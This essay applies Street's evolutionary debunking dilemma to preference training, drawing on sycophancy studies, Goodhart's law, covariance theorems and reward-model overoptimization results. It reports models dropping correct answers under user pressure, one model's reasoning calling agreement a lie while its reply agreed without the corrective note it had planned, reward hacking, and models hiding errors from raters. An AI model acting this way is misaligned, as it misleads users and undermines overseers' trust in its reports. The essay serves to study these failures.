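# Sycophancy and reward-model overoptimization as evidence that approval diverges from correctness

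## What the coincidence horn says, and how approval shapes a model

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from human approval. People compare a model's responses, and its developer adjusts the model toward the kind they preferred. The answers people approve of are often correct, but people can also prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. A well-known sign of this is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user it should correct.

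In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a sincere, persistent and mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user believed that stoplights sense waiting cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a commercial model, correctly said at the start that they detect metal electromagnetically, and it still held firmly to this at turn 9. At turn 12, the user disagreed again without new evidence or argument, and the model said that the weight sensors were real. Its reasoning text just before this reply described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply contained no such note. Across 100 questions that rest on a false assumption, the four commercial models in the study failed to hold the correct position in between 65% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of conversations.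 The model lacked the right answer from the beginning in only a handful of those failures.

Giving way to an objection can also improve a model's accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) put multiple-choice questions to four small open models and met every answer, right or wrong, with the same bare expression of doubt. When Qwen3-4B had room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. Lee derives that if a model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, the objection raises accuracy whenever the model's starting accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B that threshold is about 76%, and the model started at 66%. The same tendency to yield can therefore raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another, and an answer key is needed to determine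 which has happened.

Moral questions have no agreed answers against which to check a model's verdicts. If training favours what people approve of, and a model will give up a true claim about stoplights to agree with someone, its verdicts on lying or punishment may also be unreliable. Moral philosophers have debated a similar worry about humans for two decades, with evolution in the place of training. The question here is whether the measured gaps between approval and correctness support one half of that argument when approval takes the place of reproductive fitness.

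### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argued against realism about value, which includes moral realism. Realists, as she defines them, hold that at least some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, judgments about reasons, approval and disapproval. The independence has to be strong, because an antirealist can also agree that people make moral mistakes, for instance by holding that what someone has reason to do is whatever that person would judge after full reflection. Realists hold that the truth would be the same even if all our attitudes, including reflective ones, had been different.

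Street's empirical premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. A creature that saw an act's danger to its own life as a reason to do it, or kinship with someone as a reason to harm them, would leave few descendants. Across cultures, people judge that survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that favours should be returned. Hardly anyone holds the opposite judgments, although they are logically possible. Chimpanzees also seem to treat a past favour as a reason to return it.

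She thinks selection acted on an unreflective tendency to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than on finished moral opinions, and that such tendencies then shaped the judgments people put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not theirs, she thinks our considered morality would have differed in a loosely corresponding way. Our system of evaluative judgments is therefore "saturated with evolutionary influence". She argues only that certain philosophical consequences follow if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she describes them.

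A realist who grants the premise must explain how those selective pressures relate to the independent truths. The realist can say either that the two are related or that they are not. The second answer leads to the coincidence horn, a horn being one branch of a dilemma. Street compares this position to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course, though they have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. A boat will occasionally wash up on Bermuda anyway, and selection may occasionally have pushed our ancestors toward a true judgment, but only by chance.

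The number of logically possible evaluative judgments is huge, and they include such oddities as the judgment that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. A process unaffected by which judgments are true would be very unlikely to settle on a system that is mostly true. Street calls such a match a fluke, and adds that it would be astoundingly convenient for the realist. She also denies that reflection could correct the errors, since people can test an evaluative judgment only against others that the same forces shaped. This leaves the sceptical result that most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.

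Realism alone does not lead to this horn, because our attitudes could still respond to truths that don't depend on them. A fire burns whatever anyone thinks about it, but an animal that failed to notice fires would soon be hurt or killed, so evolution can explain why beliefs about fires are mostly right. A realist might hope to explain moral beliefs in a similar way, which is the other horn of the dilemma.

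Street calls that reply the tracking account. It holds that selection favoured certain evaluative judgments because they were true, and that seeing such truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. She treats it as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, her adaptive link account. On this account, the judgments spread because they connected circumstances with useful responses, much as a reflex connects a hot surface with the withdrawal of the hand, and their truth or falsity played no part. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring cared for them, and so left more of them. This explanation doesn't require independent moral truths, so its defender need not explain how grasping one could have helped anyone, given that such truths can't physically harm people. It also covers judgments that many people now reject, such as the feeling that outsiders deserve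 worse treatment, which a realist can hardly explain by saying that selection favoured the truth. Street concludes that the tracking account is untenable and that the realist has no alternative to it.

That last step is open to challenge. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a philosophy seminar, argues that Street uses "tracking" in two senses. Selection may have pushed our judgments toward the truth, but not because their truth aided reproduction. Some further fact might explain why a judgment is both useful and true. For example, caring for children keeps them alive, which aids reproduction and, on most moral views, is also part of why the care is right. Street replies that anyone who offers such an explanation already relies on the moral judgments in dispute. The handout also points out that even if her argument succeeds, it leaves a choice between antirealism and scepticism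 about our moral judgments.

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts a thought experiment from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce exactly that belief. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have worked just as well if the belief were false. Street goes further, from "unsupported" to "probably mostly wrong", and that step depends on the huge space of possible values. Dale and Saad describe the standing of evolutionary debunking arguments as extremely controversial.

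### Where approval enters training

Developers usually make a language model in three stages, and approval plays a different part in each.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) stress in *Certainty robustness* that the objective is to reduce prediction error, not to assess whether the text is true. No rater judges the model's output during this stage. Approval affects the model only indirectly, through what people chose to write and keep and what the developer chose to include. But the text is full of moral judgments, so the model finishes pretraining with a large stock of human moral opinion to draw on.

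Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI's May 2025 post *expanding on sycophancy* describes these as a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Approval filters the examples, because someone has to decide which responses count as ideal. When an existing model writes them, the new model can learn whatever earlier raters rewarded in the existing one.

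The most direct pressure comes from preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowd-workers see several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model (the paper calls it a preference model), to predict which response people would favour. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The crowd-workers thus supply the human judgment, and the reward model's predictions of it then determine which responses become more likely. Users may add to the pressure later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also uses the thumbs-up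 and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's replies.

Training resembles natural selection fairly closely. Responses vary, some score better than others, and training strengthens whatever in the model produced the better ones. But approval is not the only selecting force. OpenAI mentions reward signals from a variety of sources, and in mathematics or programming a developer can reward an answer for passing a check. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning does very well where answers are verifiable, but that normative reasoning has no rule-based verifier. Some developers replace the human rater with another model, often guided by written principles. The ratings then depend on the judgment of the people who chose the principles and trained the rater, so there is still no independent check on whether a moral verdict is true.

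### The argument with approval in place of fitness

Street's argument would work even if something other than evolution had shaped our values. *Applications in Metaethics* gives the example of an alien investigator, who would face a version of the dilemma even if non-evolutionary causes had produced the alien or it had popped into existence five minutes ago. Dale and Saad brought debunking arguments into the study of AI by asking which values developers should give AI systems if evolution has distorted our own. This section instead applies the coincidence horn of Street's dilemma to the training process itself.

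1. Some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, raters' approval included.
2. Selection for approval has strongly shaped the moral verdicts that a trained model gives.
3. Approval is unrelated to moral truth: raters are neither more nor less likely to favour a moral verdict if it is true. (This is the premise on which the measurements bear.)
4. Nothing else in the model's training, and no reasoning that it carries out afterwards, steers its verdicts toward moral truth.
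5. So many moral outlooks are possible that a process unrelated to moral truth would be very unlikely to arrive at a mostly true one.

It follows that if a trained model's moral verdicts are mostly right, they are right by coincidence.

The argument assumes realism in premise 1 in order to challenge it. Someone who thinks that moral truth consists in what people would approve of after reflection can reject that assumption, and can then easily see how approval and moral truth might be connected. The improbability in premise 5 applies to a whole body of verdicts being right across many unrelated questions. One correct verdict would not be surprising, since a blind guess on a single yes-or-no question is right half the time.

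*Reasoning or Rhetoric* (2026) offers an argument for premise 2. It says that training of this kind rewards outputs that human raters or their AI stand-ins judge ethically appropriate, so appeals to human rights, universal principles and the reduction of harm earn high rewards whether or not the model has internalised any such principle. This is the adaptive link account with raters as the environment, since a way of talking spreads through the model's behaviour because of its effect on whoever does the scoring. The explanation is plausible, but it accounts for the style of moral talk more readily than for the content of the verdicts. Some of that content surely came from pretraining, which also makes premise 4 vulnerable. If human moral writing is broadly correct, a model could have picked up true verdicts before any rater scored its outputs. To block this objection, a defender of the recast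 argument would need something like Street's original case against the people who did the writing.

The argument depends most on premise 3. *Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to asserting it, arguing that raters are typically not experts in ethics, that they struggle to evaluate complex arguments, and that training therefore rewards an approval signal based on formatting, apparent confidence and the raters' own biases "rather than normative ground truth". Raters may have these faults without their judgments being worthless. A rater who is swayed by confident prose may also notice when an answer is cruel or absurd, in which case approval would carry some information about moral truth, along with a lot of noise.

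Approval also differs from fitness in a way that favours the realist. Natural selection has no aim, whereas a rater is often trying to pick the better answer. A rater who knows how stoplights work can prefer the true answer about them because it is true. A tracking account is therefore far less strange for approval than for evolution, at least for facts that raters can know, and experiments can test whether it succeeds there. Approval might also turn out to be negatively correlated with truth. Street puts that possibility on the same horn as the absence of any relation, since neither helps the realist, but the measured correlation would be negative in the first case and zero in the second.

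### Approval, correctness and learned reward

Experiments on sycophancy and reward-model overoptimization measure three quantities that published discussions often conflate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. Correctness, written R*, is what the developer wants, such as a program that works or a right answer about a text. Approval is a human rater's judgment under the conditions in which ratings are collected. Those conditions are seldom ideal. In this study, raters had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. Learned reward is the score from an automatic stand-in for raters, used in training because asking a person about every response would cost too much.

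There are two gaps between these quantities. The reward–approval gap is the difference between what the reward model scores highly and what the raters it imitates would approve of. Wen and colleagues cite a model trained against a reward model that had learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. It produced long, lower-quality responses that scored well but that readers would not necessarily have liked. The approval–correctness gap is the difference between what raters approve of and what is correct, and it appears when a wrong answer persuades them. Wen and colleagues consider this gap more harmful, since people who can see that an output is bad can at least reject it.

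If all three quantities are on the same scale, the gaps add up:

learned reward − correctness = (learned reward − approval) + (approval − correctness)

A study that finds reward rising while correctness stays flat has measured the left-hand side but has not shown which term on the right is responsible. The reward model might be a poor copy of reliable raters, in which case more ratings or a better reward model would help. Or it might be an accurate copy of raters who are easily fooled, and a better copy would reproduce their mistakes more exactly.

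In their programming task, Wen and colleagues approximated human judgment with a simple rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with those of their human raters at 0.59, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Two human raters correlated with each other at 0.63, so the rule matched a rater almost as well as a second rater did. Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. These figures suggest that the gap between the raters and the truth was larger than the gap between the rule and the raters, although 0.49 is still well above zero.

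Premise 3 of the recast argument is about approval and truth, so only the gap between approval and correctness bears on it directly. Studies of the gap between reward and approval don't measure this, because a reward model could go badly wrong under heavy optimization even if its raters were excellent judges, or it could perfectly copy raters who were hopeless ones.

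## The theory: when selecting for approval lowers correctness

A developer who trains on approval uses it as a proxy for correctness. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

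"Collapse" is vague. Under selection pressure, a proxy might only become less informative about the goal, lose all connection with it, or become negatively correlated with it. The difference matters for premise 3, which claims that approval loses all connection with moral truth.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Likewise, the answer with the highest approval out of a hundred ranks first partly because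 it is good and partly because it happened to get a favorable rater.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Sometimes the observer fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over a short stretch. Other times the relationship itself changes, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge and the gauge starts to read low. Raters who judge ordinary answers well could do much worse on the long, expert-sounding arguments that heavy training might produce.

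In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without improving what students learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

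Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the usual example, which may be untrue, a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras for the reward. A language model would do something similar if it learned what its raters could check and made errors only where they couldn't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets this mechanism aside because the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but treats it as plausible for later models.

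### What noise does on its own

Suppose that approval equals correctness plus noise, where the noise (a rater's mood, say, or a careless reading) has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. The expected correctness of an answer then depends on its approval in a simple way:

expected correctness = approval × Var(correctness) / (Var(correctness) + Var(noise))

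Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The fraction is always between 0 and 1. If correctness has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 4, the fraction is 0.2. An answer that scores five points above average for approval will then be, on average, one point above average for correctness, with the other four points coming from noise.

Because the fraction is never negative, expected correctness always rises with approval. If a developer picks the most approved of 100 answers, that answer will have an approval of about 5.6 and a correctness of about 1.1 on average. If the developer could see correctness and pick the most correct answer instead, its correctness would be about 2.5. Noise removes more than half of the possible gain, but the most approved answer is still well above average in correctness.

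*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a statistician can use Bayes' theorem to shrink each score by the right amount. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because multiplying every score by 0.2 leaves the same answer on top. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that regressional Goodhart is just the error one should expect from an imperfect measure, while Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection seems right for the recast argument. A noisy guide to the truth is still related to the truth, so noise alone doesn't support premise 3.

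The bell curve matters here because it makes extreme errors very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur (the tail of the distribution). They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

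Large rating errors can undo the gain from selecting for approval. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters give a right answer one point and a wrong one none. A glitch adds between 5 and 50 points to one answer in ten, regardless of whether it is right. If the developer keeps every answer with at least one point, 91% of them are right. If the developer keeps only answers with at least ten points, only glitched answers remain, and the share of right answers drops back to about half. The share can't drop below half as long as the errors are independent of correctness, because a right answer is then at least as likely as a wrong one to clear any cutoff. Selection can lower correctness below its starting level only if the errors in approval are related to correctness.

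### When appeal goes with error

They often could be. Let appeal stand for everything besides correctness that wins approval, such as a confident tone, flattery or agreement with what the user already thinks. Approval is then correctness plus appeal. The number that matters is the slope, which gives the expected change in correctness for each extra point of approval:

slope = Cov(correctness, approval) / Var(approval)

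Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. If the variance of correctness is still 1 and that of appeal is still 4, and all the variables are jointly normal with an average of zero, then the numerator is 1 plus the covariance of correctness with appeal, and the denominator is 5 plus twice that covariance.

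| Covariance of correctness and appeal | Variance of approval | Slope | Expected correctness of an answer 2 points above average approval | Relation of approval to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | partial |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | absent |
| −1.5 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 | inverse |

The raters value correctness equally in every row. Given two equally appealing answers, they always prefer the more correct one. The rows differ only in which answers are available to the raters. In the bottom row, appealing answers are wrong so often that a high score is a sign of error. Evidence that raters value truth therefore doesn't refute premise 3, and evidence that they reward flattery doesn't establish it.

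In this model, the relation is absent only when the covariance exactly equals minus the variance of correctness, and a small departure from that value produces a partial or an inverse relation. Raters could also produce a slope of zero by giving correctness no credit and rewarding an appeal unrelated to it. That would be closer to Street's picture of a boat drifting with the wind and tides.

The covariance depends on the question as well as the raters. A correct answer may well be the more satisfying one when a user asks out of curiosity, but it has to contradict a user who has just stated a false belief. The same raters could therefore give a positive slope on the first kind of prompt and a negative slope on the second.

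### Sycophancy as a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts where the user holds a false belief. They measure sycophancy as the rate at which a model endorses such beliefs, and ask when preference training raises that rate above the starting model's.

They treat training as a trade-off. The developer wants high reward but also wants the model to stay close to where it began, and so subtracts a penalty for KL distance, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved. A single number, the optimization strength, sets how much reward counts against the penalty. The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

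new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(strength × reward) / *Z*

Each answer gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. *Z* is the average weight under the starting model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. To find the new rate of agreement, take the average of agreement times weight and divide it by the average weight. After subtraction of the old rate, what remains is by definition a covariance:

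change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(strength × reward)) / *Z*

On a given prompt, preference training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the exponential of the reward across the starting model's responses. Over a set of prompts, sycophancy increases exactly when the average change in agreement is positive.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, agreeing answers earn one more unit of reward than corrections, and the strength is 1. Each agreeing answer then gets a weight of *e*, about 2.72, and each correction a weight of 1. This changes the odds of agreement from 30:70 to about 82:70, which raises the rate to about 54%. If corrections earn the extra unit instead, the rate falls to about 14%. Training is the same in both cases, so whether agreement rises or falls depends on which answer earns more reward.

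The effect also depends on how often the model agrees to begin with. A model that agrees 1% of the time would reach only 2.7% under the same reward, and one that never agrees would stay at 0%, because the reward multiplies the starting rate. Shapira and colleagues note that this largely protects a model that is confident in its own knowledge.

Under weak optimization, the exponential is nearly linear, so agreement increases if its average reward is higher than that of correction. Strong optimization gives much more weight to rare, very high rewards, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that corrections always get a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers are clumsy and get −1, and the other 10% are persuasive and get 3. The average reward for agreement is then 0.6 lower than for correction, and optimizing at a strength of 0.1 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to about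 29%. With the same raters and rewards, a strength of 1 raises it from 30% to about 50%, because persuasive answers become much more common.

Overoptimization often means that correctness improves for a while and then declines as the proxy continues to rise, as happened in simulations with reward models. The jointly normal variables in the table can't produce this pattern. If training optimizes approval directly, the formula implies that expected correctness changes by the strength times the covariance of correctness with approval, which is 1, 0 and −0.5 in the three rows. As the strength increases, expected correctness therefore rises steadily in the first row, stays constant in the second and falls steadily in the third. A rise followed by a decline requires unusual tails or a relationship between approval and correctness that changes as training changes the model.

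A developer can also use the reward to choose among a model's answers without changing the model. In best-of-*n* selection, the model drafts *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for this method, where an answer's weight depends only on its rank, not on the size of its reward advantage. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, best-of-8 raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 94%, the chance that at least one of eight drafts agrees.

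### How the raters' bias gets into the reward

Optimization amplifies a tilt in the reward but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues look for its source in the comparisons that a reward model learns from. Developers commonly convert these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of a rater preferring one answer to another are *e* raised to the difference between the two answers' rewards. An advantage of one unit, as in the example above, means that raters prefer the agreeing answer about 73% of the time.

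Even a much weaker preference can have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its advantage is only 0.2. This raises the model's agreement from 30% to 34% at a strength of 1, and to 76% at a strength of 10. A model can therefore become far more sycophantic than one would guess from its raters' choices.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can directly make the learned reward favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues average, across all such pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the raters' preferences fit the model's assumptions and there are enough data, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is positive.

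Agreement can win a majority of raters' votes even when the reward favours correction. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth they choose the correction 99% of the time because the agreeing answer is outrageous. Agreement wins about 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction because the strong dislike of a few bad answers outweighs the mild preference for many others.

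Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Another theorem allows for this by requiring the bias to exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's average error on these pairs. If all the preference probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the average error is two percentage points, a bias above about 0.22 guarantees a tilt toward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would prefer answers that agree with a false claim. Raters may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without believing it, or they may share the user's mistake and reward the answer because it seems true to them. The second possibility leads them to conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. In either case, the bias favors whichever opinion the user holds,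 so raters can reward opposite claims in two conversations about the same topic. Balancing the opinions in a dataset therefore won't remove this bias.

### What the computations found

To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, by having the user either suggest a wrong answer or doubt the model's first reply. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, half instructed to endorse the mistake and half to correct it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses received a higher average reward than the correcting ones. The rate was slightly higher when the user doubted the model's first reply.

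Those figures also mean that the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts. Reward and correctness seem only partly related here, and the relation is positive on some questions and negative on others.

The researchers also tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the reward difference and applied best-of-*n* selection to each group. As *n* grew, sycophancy rose in the group where agreement earned the higher reward and fell in the group where correction did, as the theory predicts. A model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model it came from.

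We can infer less about raters from these computations than from the theorems. The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any pattern, so any tilt in the reward must come from the raters. Actual reward models learn from limited data and also make mistakes, so we can't separate the reward–approval gap from the approval–correctness gap using the scores alone. The wording of the responses may also affect the scores, since a model instructed to endorse or correct a claim can produce answers it would seldom give unprompted.

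Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the training outcome that stops sycophancy from increasing, which amounts to a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the 30% example, a penalty of one unit of reward returns the rate to 30%. To apply the penalty, a developer must reliably detect agreement and know which of the users' beliefs are false. The developer can look up whether a belief about stoplights is false, but would have to settle a moral dispute before knowing which beliefs about it are false.

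### The same equation in evolutionary biology

Biologists have long used a formula of this kind. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) traces it to papers that George Price published from 1970 onward, and lists applications from kin selection to the selection of music loops. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness + E(fitness × change in trait) / average fitness

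E stands for an average over the population. The first part is selection. For example, if taller plants leave more offspring, the next generation is taller. The second part, transmission, covers differences between parents and their own offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

The sycophancy theorem is the first part. The population is the set of answers the starting model might give, and the trait is agreement with the false belief. An answer's fitness is its weight, *e* raised to the power of strength times reward, and the average fitness is *Z*. In the 30% example, dividing the covariance of 0.36 by the average fitness of 1.52 gives a change of 0.24, which raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. The transmission part is zero because the idealized training changes how common each answer is without changing the answer itself.

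The comparison between approval and fitness is literal in this respect, and it also lets us state premise 3 precisely. If the trait is the truth of a moral verdict, and fitness is the weight the verdict earns through approval, then premise 3 is the claim that their covariance is zero. Nobody can calculate this covariance without knowing which verdicts are true, but a realist who wants to answer the recast argument on this point needs it to be positive.

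The match isn't very remarkable, though, because the Price equation holds wherever some members of a population become more common than others, whatever the cause. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the equation as "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law". *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that one law covers both learning algorithms and natural selection, but the recast argument relies only on the accounting.

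A theory based only on selection also omits much of what training does. In experiments on multi-step reasoning problems, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning learned which of its existing strategies to use on which problems within about 40 training steps. Much of the later gain came from getting better at the strategies themselves. Models that knew only one strategy, and so had little to select from, still reached perfect accuracy on one class of problem. This improvement belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, which the sycophancy theorem sets to zero.

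Pure selection, by contrast, can only favour verdicts that the starting model already gives some of the time. If those verdicts were mostly true, a covariance of zero would leave them mostly true. The recast argument therefore also needs premise 4, that nothing else steers verdicts toward the truth.

The equation also doesn't show why an answer gets the weight it does. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models the training of AI agents as selection, notes that its own measure of how often an action brings a reward doesn't record who evaluates the agent or by what criteria. A rater who checked a claim and a rater who liked its tone could reward the same answer equally often. Street's tracking and adaptive link accounts differ on whether judgments spread because they are true or because of their effects. A covariance can show that approval and truth go together, but not which of these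 explanations is correct.

Finally, the theorem treats each prompt separately, but real training adjusts one set of parameters shared by all prompts, so a habit rewarded on one task can spread to others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on a range of models and training procedures.

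In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward became dominant by the end of training if the tasks were varied enough, even when it was very rare at the start. Skill at guessing what the rater wants to hear would help with nearly all prompts, whereas specific knowledge, such as how stoplights work, helps with very few. If the toy model is right, varied training on approval would strengthen that skill, including on moral questions where no rater had compared two answers.

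## Simulations in which one reward model stands in for human raters

Researchers would ideally learn how approval responds to heavy training by asking people to rate a model's responses at every stage, but measuring small differences takes many ratings, which soon becomes expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). OpenAI had trained this model on human preferences, and the researchers treated its scores as the gold standard.

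The gold model scored the responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred. Other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels from up to 90,000 comparisons. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers against one of these proxies, either by best-of-*n* selection with up to 60,000 drafts per prompt or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell.

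### The fitted curves

Let *d* be the square root of the KL distance between the optimized model and the starting model. With gold reward measured from the starting model's average, the curves that fitted best were:

best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the early gain, β sets how fast it erodes, and both vary with the proxy and method. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial rather than derivation. However, after they chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

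For best-of-*n*, the KL distance is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of drafts. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration.

| Drafts per prompt (*n*) | KL distance | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

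Gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here, or about 1,400 drafts. Most of the gain comes within the first hundred drafts, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only about 7% of it. Gold reward would return to zero at *d* = 5, but that would take about 200 billion drafts. Best-of-*n* is a weak form of optimization because the distance grows so slowly with *n*.

Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. Without a penalty, *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The formula puts the peak in gold reward at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and the return to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. At a given KL distance, reinforcement learning tends to gain less than best-of-*n* and to overoptimize less, so KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against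 proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for the peak in these curves, using the covariances discussed earlier. The paper studies a soft version of best-of-*n*, which picks a response at random but gives high-scoring responses better odds. As the preference for high scores grows, expected gold reward rises while gold reward and proxy rank have a positive covariance among the selected responses, peaks when that covariance reaches zero, and falls once it is negative.

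Optimization thus passes through zero covariance before it starts to lower gold reward. If the proxy had been unrelated to gold reward from the start, selecting on it would have left gold reward flat. The rise and subsequent fall in gold reward shows that the proxy carried real information about it and that selection used this information up.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly made the decline later and milder. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies did little better than chance. Going from one pass to four over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons made it much better.

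Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable model could plausibly find a proxy's flaws sooner. The larger model started from a better gold score and had less to gain. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

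They also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL distance, but it didn't measurably improve the gold reward at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

They could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model obeys:

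gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

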